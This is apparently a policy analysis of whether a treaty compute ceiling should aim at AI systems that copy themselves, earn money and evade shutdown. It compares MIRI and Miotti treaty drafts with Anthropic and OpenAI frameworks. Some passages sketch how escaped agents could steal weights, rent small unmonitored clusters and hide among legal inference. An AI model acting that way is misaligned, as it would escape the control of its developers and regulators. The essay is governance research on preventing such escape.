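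Governments have been vaguer about replication since then. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but did not mention replication or compute.

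Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, then signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November. The signatories name loss of control as a risk, and the developers among them promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control". That promise does not cover a system that has escaped and is running on machines it rents. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed either document.

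The scientists and campaigners have also shifted their attention. At the 2026 IDAIS meeting, participants concentrated on cyberattacks and biological misuse and treated loss of control as a future challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). CeSIA has signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which calls for an independently verified limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Segerie has written that current systems still cannot replicate at full scale on the internet, but that self-improvement is "only a few inches away". Although the Beijing signatories put copying and improvement in the same red line, a treaty aimed at self-improvement would need different tests and might need a different ceiling.

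### From a red line to a ceiling

A red line on replication prohibits a capability, whereas a ceiling limits the amount of computation used in training. A developer could obey the red line with an enormous model that cannot replicate, or break it with a small one that can. People can also take the danger seriously without wanting a compute limit. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group of experts, lists self-replication among the catastrophic risks but deliberately leaves compute thresholds out of its definition of frontier AI. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, which is much milder than banning them.

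The best argument for moving from the red line to a ceiling rests on the burden of proof. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to demonstrate, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the red lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers demonstrate this to their national authorities. If no developer can do so before training, the rule in effect bans every run large enough to leave serious doubt. Supporters then need only identify a level of compute below which experts are confident that ARA will not appear, rather than the exact amount that produces it.

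Negotiators would also have to allow for progress after they agreed on the number. Let C be the smallest amount of training compute that might produce an ARA-capable model with today's methods. Suppose that better algorithms will divide C by a before the next review, and that future scaffolds and fine-tuning will improve a finished model as much as multiplying its training compute by k. The ceiling should then satisfy

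ceiling ≤ C / (a × k)

With invented values of 10^25 FLOP for C, 3 for a and 5 for k, the ceiling would be about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Regular reviews can keep *a* small. Miotti's draft would have the parties meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and Scholefield and colleagues also cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Reviews do not help with *k* in the same way, because a lower ceiling applies only to new training runs. A model that was legal when released may become capable of ARA years later through better scaffolds. The original ceiling therefore has to allow for everything people might add to the model while copies of it exist, which is very hard to estimate.

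A training-compute ceiling also assumes that compute is the constraint that limits developers. Segerie observed in 2024 that developers of open models were somewhat behind in compute but not far behind in technique, and feared a very bad outcome if data or technique were the real constraint. In that case, a compute ceiling would offer little protection.

### Why use replication as the trigger

Autonomous replication is easier to observe than many of the other dangers on which a ceiling could be based. The Beijing signatories also drew red lines against seeking undue power and against consistently misleading developers or regulators. Inspectors may never agree on what counts as undue power, and a system that misleads them well will pass their tests. To test for replication, they can check whether a copy on another machine answers requests, or whether an agent has earned more than it spent.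 The World Economic Forum (2025) uses unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line, and argues that clear limits on behaviour could be a starting point for building provably safe systems.

Replication is also directly linked to irreversible harm. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats some AI capabilities as unacceptable everywhere because they could cause large-scale, irreversible harm to society. A system that can sustain itself makes other failures harder to reverse, whether its aims are malicious or just badly specified. Negotiators could therefore agree to prevent replication without first agreeing on whether AI systems have goals of their own. Rival states would also share an interest in this, since the copies could rent machines in any country.

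A cautious ceiling relies on models clearly failing replication tests, so the tests do not have to prove that a model is dangerous. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, considers clear failures more informative than passes.

However, the claim that autonomous replication is irreversible depends on whether the copies could survive determined efforts to remove them, which inspectors cannot safely test. Supporters therefore set the trigger earlier, at a model's ability to copy itself and earn money. They accept that this would ban some models whose copies a competent cloud company could have removed in an afternoon.

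## The case that replication is the wrong target

Critics doubt that escaped copies would pose a serious threat. Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) drew a long reply from another AI researcher, who did not find ARA a compelling threat. Their debate was about what people in AI safety should worry about, and neither proposed a FLOP figure. But if the critic is right, a ceiling set to block ARA would ban many useful models to prevent a fairly small danger.

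### Life at the fringes of society

The critic expects that escaped AI systems would constantly have to fend off people trying to detect them and shut them down, and that the more active they were, the easier they would be to find. An operation that spent millions of dollars on computing power would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which investigators have many ways to pursue. The critic concedes that the crimes themselves might be hard to stop, but thinks it would be relatively easy to stop the systems from spending the proceeds on computers.

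Honest work might not support them either, because they would compete with agents that companies run legally. Suppose an escaped agent pays $1.00 an hour for a GPU, while a company with a bulk discount pays $0.60. If competition pushes the price of an hour's work down to $0.80, the company earns 20 cents and the escaped agent loses 20 cents. The agent that wrote product descriptions for online shops at a slight profit would probably be among the first to go out of business. An agent could avoid these losses by stealing its computing power, or by doing work that legitimate companies will not do, such as fraud, but either would give the police more reason to look for it.

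The critic limits this argument to models at roughly human level or slightly above, because superintelligent systems could overcome all these obstacles and would be terrible to have at large. Another researcher in the discussion thought that governments might struggle to eliminate every copy of even these models, but agreed that governments could keep the copies to a small share of the world's computing power.

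### Keeping up with the laboratories

The escaped copies would also have to keep improving, because defenders will use better models every year. They would have to match the progress of the leading laboratories with far less computing power. The critic compares them to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. The programme could cause trouble, but it would matter less as the other two countries advanced.

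Epoch AI's growth rate gives a rough idea of the gap. If the laboratories' largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a group of copies with a hundredth of a laboratory's computing power would be behind by

ln(100) / ln(5) ≈ 2.9 years.

It would stay 2.9 years behind only if its own computing power also grew fivefold a year. If its computing power stayed the same, it would fall another year behind every year.

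But the copies might not have to do their own training. Agents that were good at hacking could steal a laboratory's newer weights. Segerie agreed with the critic that evolution is much slower than deliberate design, but expected open-source developers to do much of the designing by finding better ways to compress models and run them across scattered machines. The lag would then depend on how far the best available weights trailed the frontier, which could be much less than 2.9 years.

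A ceiling complicates the argument further. The copies fall behind because the laboratories keep advancing, and a ceiling is meant to slow that advance. Segerie pointed out that escaped systems might continue to develop during a pause. The critic replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle escaped agents.

That reply overlooks why escaped copies would be harder to find than other AI projects. Inspectors enforce a ceiling by watching large clusters, but they would have to watch small ones to find escaped copies, and the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Other AI projects also need human employees, who make a secret project easier to trace. A third researcher in the discussion guessed that fairly powerful escaped AI systems might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

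Some people who share the critic's view also worry that regulation could keep the best models from defenders. A ban on new training would not do this immediately, since defenders could keep using their existing models, but over time the copies might catch up with those models through better software. The fringe argument is therefore strongest without a ceiling. With one, it matters a great deal whether any ARA-capable model already existed when the treaty took effect.

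### Models that people deploy on purpose

The critic is much more worried about AI systems that never escape. While a few rogue copies struggle to keep running, people will deliberately deploy millions of other models, some possibly misaligned, on very sensitive tasks such as improving AI itself. A model used inside an AI company does not need to earn money, rent servers or hide from the police. The company pays for its computers and gives it access to valuable systems, perhaps with few controls. Such a model could do serious damage even if it could not keep itself running without the company.

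Anthropic seems to have similar priorities. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as the first autonomy threat, and argues that customers' use of the company's models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than the company's internal use.

This weakens the case for basing a ceiling on replication alone, though the two dangers overlap. A misaligned model inside a laboratory might use its access to copy its weights to an outside machine, and it would then matter whether the copy could support itself. But a test of whether a model can operate independently gives little information about what it could do with its developer's full support.

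### A benchmark that became a threat

According to the critic, evaluators put so much work into measuring ARA, even if it describes the danger poorly, because researchers introduced it mainly as a benchmark. It roughly tracks other dangers and is more concrete and easier to measure than they are. The critic says people then began to treat the benchmark as a threat in its own right, and reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where ARC Evals began, regrets how far this has gone. That report comes from a private conversation, so it should carry less weight than a statement from Christiano would.

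The published record partly supports this account. Kinniment and colleagues wanted their measurements to inform security decisions, as a benchmark would, but they also worried about systems multiplying outside human control. METR, the group that coined the term ARA, has since taken it seriously as a threat. It analysed rogue replication as a threat model, meaning a worked-out account of how a capability could lead to harm. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, METR considered the possibility that rogue agents could scale up to the equivalent of millions of people.

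### How Anthropic demoted replication

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more capable. Early versions grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the stricter ASL-3 set for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. In version 1.0, from September 2023, one threshold was showing "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

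Version 2.0, from October 2024, changed replication from a trigger into one of the reasons for watching a more general skill. Anthropic would test whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Air and colleagues describe replication itself as a checkpoint that does not by itself require ASL-3, but strictly speaking the checkpoint was this software engineering ability. Anthropic regarded it as a step towards automated AI research and towards other abilities that "may warrant similar attention", giving autonomous replication as the example. The company aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

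Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether, according to Air and colleagues. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives general reasons for rewriting the policy:

- Capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Models had come close to some of them, and the company could not tell for certain whether they had crossed.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
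- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that considers protection of weights against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

None of these objections is a reason to think replication is harmless. The complaint about ambiguity counts against a ceiling based on replication, because inspectors with less access than the developer would have even more trouble deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. But it counts at least as much against the automation of AI research, the threshold that has since become more prominent.

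Anthropic (2026) admitted in its version history in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached an earlier form of this threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.1 followed in April, partly because readers had said the new wording could be clearer. The threshold is AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which a reader could have taken to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Negotiators who targeted self-improvement instead of replication would probably face similar arguments about definitions, but between rival governments.

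### How OpenAI demoted replication

In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* split Model Autonomy, the category that had included replication, into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, for which the company sets capability thresholds and prepares safeguards. Long-range autonomy became a Research Category, as did autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). For Research Categories, the company studies the threat and develops tests. Air and colleagues note that replication therefore no longer determines whether OpenAI may release a model.

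OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The threat must be severe enough to cause harm on that scale, it must be something people could not already bring about with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says the threat models for ARA and long-range autonomy are "not yet sufficiently mature", and that both could qualify later. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* still lists ARA among the areas that could pose risks of severe harm.

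The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks it is a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially when the danger is an autonomous system. The objection is fair, since a threat model may be immature because the danger is remote or because few people have worked on it.

OpenAI's definition also makes the demotion less significant than it looks. To count as ARA, a model must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using any capability from a Tracked Category. An agent that broke into well-defended servers to run its copies could therefore come under cybersecurity, and one that sped up its own development could come under self-improvement. ARA then covers only agents that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars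 of damage by fairly ordinary criminal means. OpenAI could reasonably consider such agents unlikely and still take many of the agents Segerie describes very seriously under other headings.

### Why a company's rule is not a ceiling

Both companies still have good reasons of their own to give replication a lower priority. They mostly keep their weights private, so they can switch off any agent that depends on their servers. A treaty can't rely on that ability, because it also has to cover developers who publish their weights.

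Companies also write their rules with competitors in mind. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's rules let it lower its requirements, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. A treaty is meant to solve this competition problem, so a threshold that a company abandons when acting alone might still suit states acting together.

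The rules also stop development under different conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A developer with adequate safeguards could therefore proceed, but a ceiling would stop it regardless. OpenAI comes closer to a ceiling by promising to halt further development at the highest level of its Tracked Categories until it has specified adequate safeguards. But this rule depends on measured or forecast capabilities rather than the amount of compute, and OpenAI has no such rule for replication.

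Anthropic gave a recent example of a release rule in November 2026, when it postponed its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The model's weights already existed, so a thief could have taken them during the delay. Anthropic also called for federal pauses in training, which would come earlier and be more like a ceiling. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Holding back a finished model may be enough for a company that trusts its own security, but supporters of a ceiling do not want to rely on that trust.

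### Whether a proxy can set the level

The companies' decisions therefore settle little about a treaty. The critic's claim that ARA is only a proxy is a more serious challenge, but a poor description of a danger can still be a good warning threshold, as the third researcher in the discussion argued. A model that cannot manage ARA probably cannot do much direct damage on its own. Once a model can manage ARA, it may need only a moderate ability to improve itself before the situation becomes frightening, and evaluators would find it hard to show that it lacked that ability.

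Segerie eventually made a similar defence. Segerie conceded that some of the post's language was too strong but still wanted a red line somewhere below human-level AI, and called ARA "one of the last arbitrary red lines before everything accelerates".

The critic agreed that ruling out ARA rules out most of the danger, but only because ARA is such a low bar. The critic thought buying computing power takes skills most people have, while the more plausible threats involve expert or superhuman hacking. When the other researcher objected that ARA would take the skills of a decent software engineer, the critic conceded this was probably right. The gap between ARA and serious danger is therefore probably smaller than the critic first suggested, but nobody in the discussion measured it.

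For a warning line, such a gap is an advantage because it gives people time to prepare. For a ceiling it is a cost, because the treaty bans every model in between. If serious danger takes ten times as much training compute as ARA, and the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a ceiling at the ARA level would stop developers about

ln(10) / ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years

before they reached the danger. If it takes a thousand times as much, they would stop 4.3 years early. They would also remain there for as long as the ceiling lasted, without whatever medicine or science the banned models might have produced. A supporter could easily accept the shorter delay as a safety margin, but the longer one is much harder to defend.

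A ceiling based on replication could also be too high, since a model that cannot support itself might still help someone make a biological weapon or sabotage the laboratory that runs it. If C stands for the smallest amount of training compute that might produce each dangerous ability, a treaty against catastrophe in general would need

ceiling < min(C for replication, C for weapons, C for sabotage, ...)

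Replication would determine the ceiling only if it took less training compute than any other dangerous capability. Anthropic's experience suggests that weapons capabilities may take less. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, whose deployment rules mainly covered chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution because its tests could not show whether the risk was high or low. Months later, METR still judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max too unreliable for rogue replication. A developer that keeps control of a model can reduce the weapons risk with filters, but anyone with the weights can run the model without them. For open-weight models, a treaty might therefore need a lower ceiling than replication alone would justify.

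## The case for a lower ceiling aimed at superintelligence

Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty draft and the November 2025 MIRI agreement both ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Both were written mostly out of concern about superintelligence, not ARA. If a ceiling that low also stopped ARA, supporters of an ARA ceiling could simply back one of these drafts. The lower ceiling would probably stop new models from gaining the ability, at least for a while, but the MIRI agreement does much less about existing models.

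### MIRI's three limits

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling need advance approval, and inspectors monitor them. Post-training has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer could not avoid this lower limit by calling the work continued pre-training. People may keep using these older models, however much compute went into them.

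MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, published at the same time, compares the ceiling with two models near the 2025 frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would prohibit training either from scratch. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

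A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest unmonitored size, would take 730 days to reach the ceiling. MIRI thinks inspectors might notice such a run, but admits that monitoring clusters of this size probably isn't reliable. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would need only 117 days, and Scher and colleagues think smaller clusters may be quite difficult to find. A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but MIRI gave this little weight.

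### Choosing a limit without knowing where the danger starts

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much training compute it takes to build a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, or to reach any other notable dangerous capability. Scaling laws don't help much, because researchers would still have to connect a model's prediction error to benchmark scores, and those scores to what the model can do in the world. The laws are also based on fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

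An ARA ceiling has the same problem. Its supporters need an estimate of C, the smallest amount of training compute that might produce an ARA-capable model, and if MIRI is right, nobody can estimate it reliably. MIRI avoids the problem by starting from models that people have already used. Models trained with roughly 10^24 FLOP existed in 2025 and did not seem dangerous in the relevant sense, so MIRI put the limit there. MIRI compares this to braking in fog when you know there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. It still calls the limit a gamble, because 10^24 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

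The drafters were also cautious because frontier models might already be close to some dangerous capabilities. As evidence, MIRI cites AI companies that could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotes of AI speeding up work inside those companies, but it does not mention replication.

The other reason for the low ceiling was that MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. It used an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years later would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, more than twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1. A ceiling that looks extremely strict in FLOP would therefore still allow new models at least as good as some near-frontier models of 2025.

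MIRI wants the ceiling to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, though it notes that someone worried about job losses might want to stop any model from surpassing the existing ones. It hopes that such dangerous AI is some way above the current frontier, but it does not know how far, so it recommends keeping new models below the frontier.

This precaution might block replication as a by-product. If every new model is weaker than the best existing one, and no existing model is capable of ARA, new models should not be capable of it either. MIRI does not need to know C for this to work, but the agreement must start before anyone trains an ARA-capable model.

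### Miotti's stricter draft

Miotti sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21. Developers may train and use models between the two thresholds if they can show appropriate safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of compute.

Miotti expects the parties to lower the moratorium threshold at their yearly reviews, as better algorithms and new prompting techniques make dangerous systems possible with less compute. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

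Miotti's ban covers the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of models above the ceiling, with no exemption for older models. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model to exceed 10^25 FLOP. It was already on sale when Miotti published the draft, and the draft would have made it illegal to use or keep.

The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training at lower precision and might argue that those operations do not count. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

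| Provision | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight begins | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | No separate limit | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Illegal to use or possess | Legal to use |
| Review conference | At least every year | Every three years |

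The longer interval in the MIRI agreement matters less than it seems, because its technical body can change the thresholds between conferences. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change them immediately for up to thirty days. After that, the change needs the Executive Council's approval, where the United States and China would each have a veto.

### New models under the ceiling

Supporters of an ARA ceiling can check 10^24 against their own requirement, which was

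ceiling ≤ C / (a × k)

Here *a* allows for better algorithms and *k* for improvements to a finished model. The MIRI agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, so if those restrictions work, *a* only has to cover the period before it starts. Two years at threefold a year gives an *a* of 9. With the same invented value of 5 for *k* as before, a ceiling of 10^24 is low enough if

C ≥ 9 × 5 × 10^24 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

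Whether C is that high depends on the definition of replication. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a frontier model from the same month as the agreement, too unreliable for rogue replication. This suggests, but does not prove, that the ceiling was low enough in 2025 to keep new models from replicating in this demanding sense. If a model only has to copy itself to another machine, the ceiling was already far too high, because models small enough to run on a personal computer could copy themselves this way.

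The agreement has a second safeguard for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers must hand over their training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing before it starts. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model, test them, and pause the run if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. Scher and colleagues do not list replication as something to test for, but inspectors could easily use the AI Security Institute's tasks to do so. They might then catch a model that can replicate even though it was trained below the ceiling.

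This safeguard depends on inspectors having time to do the work. *Article IV*, the corresponding treaty text on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three limits but counts 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the inspecting agency asks for more time. An overworked agency could therefore let a run begin without examining it. The version by Scher and colleagues is safer because it does not treat silence as approval. In both versions, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

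### The same numbers in 2026

MIRI does not appear to have revised its limits in 2026. It repeated all three in a May summary, and Scher and colleagues kept 10^24 and 10^22 in the conference version of their paper. None of the posts that MIRI's governance team listed up to September announces a change.

The case for 10^24 has since weakened. In December 2025, the same team published an analysis suggesting that algorithmic progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year, rather than threefold, for developers catching up with the frontier. If so, a two-year delay would use up far more than the margin calculated above. By MIRI's own reasoning, this calls for a lower ceiling or an earlier start.

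A model trained under the ceiling could also perform better if it runs for longer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared benchmark scores across models with different amounts of training compute, varying the number of tokens generated while answering. Ruiloba Portilla did the research on a MIRI fellowship, but the conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's. More tokens generally raised the scores, but the gains shrank and eventually stopped. Models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens.

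On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. Either way, a model at the ceiling can sometimes perform like one trained with ten times as much compute by using more tokens. If that held for replication, *k* would be at least 10, and C would have to be at least 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the ceiling to work.

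The gains from using more tokens may not carry over to replication, which requires long sequences of actions rather than answers to exam questions. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120B with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which took about a ninth of the training compute and would be legal to train under the ceiling. The larger model generally gained more from each extra token on harder benchmarks, and over five times as much on one test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more. An agent that has to earn its own running costs would also struggle to pay for 14 or 25 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training-compute thresholds are still useful but should allow for these gains, and does not propose a new threshold.

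### The models left in use

Scher and colleagues let people keep using older models partly because they see no feasible way to stop people from running those with published weights, which include many trained above 10^24 FLOP. They think governments could prevent large modifications, so they limit post-training. The exemption also preserves the benefits of existing AI, which makes the agreement easier for governments to accept.

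For preventing replication, the exemption for existing models makes the starting date more important than the ceiling. Grok 4, trained with about 500 times the permitted compute, would remain legal even if the ceiling were lowered to 10^23. An agreement that took effect in November 2025 would have exempted models that METR considered too unreliable for rogue replication. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, an agreement that takes effect two years later will exempt models trained with up to 25 times as much compute.

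Scher and colleagues write that once an AI system can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control inference as well as training, and that their framework concentrates on training. If supporters of an ARA ceiling are right about the danger, an ARA-capable model is such a system. The agreement would then need the more invasive controls that its drafters hoped to avoid by acting early.

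Its inspections would not necessarily reveal escaped copies either. One proposed method is to connect chips with low-bandwidth cables, so that they can run models but cannot train large ones. An escaped agent that rented some of these chips would appear to be running an old model, which the agreement allows. Inspectors would know where most of the world's AI chips were, which would help them shut the agent down once they had identified it. But Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, expect running models to be much harder to police than training.

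Older models could also become more capable after the agreement takes effect. Their owners could train them further, with no oversight below 10^22 FLOP, or give them better scaffolds. The 10^23 FLOP limit, as worded, applies to each post-training run, so negotiators would probably want it to cover the total across successive runs on the same model. The technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better at something important. It could respond by tightening the limits on training or unmonitored clusters, but it could not take back weights that people already had.

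On paper, Miotti's draft is better than the MIRI agreement at preventing replication, but it is much harder to adopt and only partly enforceable. Since nobody may use a model above its ceiling, a cloud company that found one on its servers would not have to work out whether a customer or an escaped agent was running it. Under the MIRI agreement, escaped copies of a popular model could go unnoticed among the many legal ones. Miotti would also have states practise stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by cutting off access through its developer's servers. That works for models whose weights are private. For open-weight models, a ban on possession would mean searching for files that fit on a consumer disk, and governments would have to persuade people to give up nearly every leading AI model.

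Governments might also wait for a rogue AI system to appear before agreeing to either draft. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a MIRI post from August 2026, considers which events might persuade them to act, and lists fully autonomous rogue AI systems among the possibilities for researchers to examine next. It warns against waiting for such an event. If governments signed the MIRI agreement only after a self-sustaining agent appeared, the model behind it would already exist, and the agreement would leave it legal to use.

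## The case for controlling weights and computing power in use instead

Some researchers think governments should put less effort into limiting future training runs and more into protecting weights and monitoring the computers that run models. Lawyers and policy researchers have made parts of this case, mostly about misuse or AI risk in general, but nobody seems to have developed it into a full answer to ARA. Applied to ARA, their argument is that a ceiling comes too late for weights that are already public, that training compute is too rough a measure to decide which models are legal, and that a self-copying agent always needs computers, which people can guard directly.

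### Weights that are already public

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists another recent release, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, among the key open-weight models.

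Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed proprietary ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar gap of about 4.4 months in METR's time horizons, which are closer than exam scores to what an escaped agent would need. These figures may understate the gap. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If a proprietary model became capable of ARA, somebody would probably publish the weights of a comparable model within a year, unless a treaty or law prevented it.

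Moonshot does not appear to have published a training-compute figure for its newest models, but the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives a rough idea. Kimi K2, from 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). Its training therefore took about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

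Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that K2's successor has 104 billion active parameters. Training it on as many tokens as K2 would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. To stay under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, Moonshot would have had to use only 1.6 trillion tokens, about a tenth as many as for K2, which is very unlikely for so strong a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning, so it took even more compute to train.

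| Model | Weights public | Training compute (FLOP) | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 10^25 or more | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 130 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | No figure |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Unpublished; about 10^25 with K2's token count | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3's total plus more reinforcement learning | 64 |
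| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Unpublished | 175 |

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from training another model like these, but it would not remove the existing ones, and other people can keep improving them. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, set up full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 for its customers and used it to train a coding agent. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working software exploits before releasing the weights, but a company able to train a model of this size might well be able to restore some of that ability.

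Governments could ban further releases of open weights without limiting training. Mozilla reports that the US government debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Like a training-compute ceiling, a ban would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

The gap matters more if the public models could become capable of ARA. If they are well short of it and better scaffolds cannot make up the difference, a ceiling could still help block ARA by preventing the training of stronger models. But a ceiling would not address the most urgent danger if the public models are already close. Better security for weights would not help with these models either, because their weights are already out, so governments would have to rely on controlling the computers that run them.

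### Compute as a filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describes compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk, as Scholefield and colleagues report. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is more sceptical. Scaling laws are observed patterns rather than laws of nature, which limits how reliably compute can measure risk.

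The Institute for Law & AI's article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, gives examples of dangerous models that a compute filter would miss. MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, took less than six hours to find tens of thousands of candidate poisons when researchers told it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Specialised models like this can need very little training compute. They weaken the case for using compute limits to prevent chemical weapons more than the case for using them to prevent ARA, since an agent that has to earn money, rent servers and recover from setbacks needs much broader skills.

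Post-training is a bigger problem for an ARA ceiling. The same article cites estimates that current methods can improve a finished model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the proprietary frontier when it came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, built on the same base, was 64 days behind in November. A rule that counted only pre-training would treat the two models as identical. Developers also get more from each operation as their methods improve. Moonshot AI says that changes to Kimi K3's architecture, data and training made it about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

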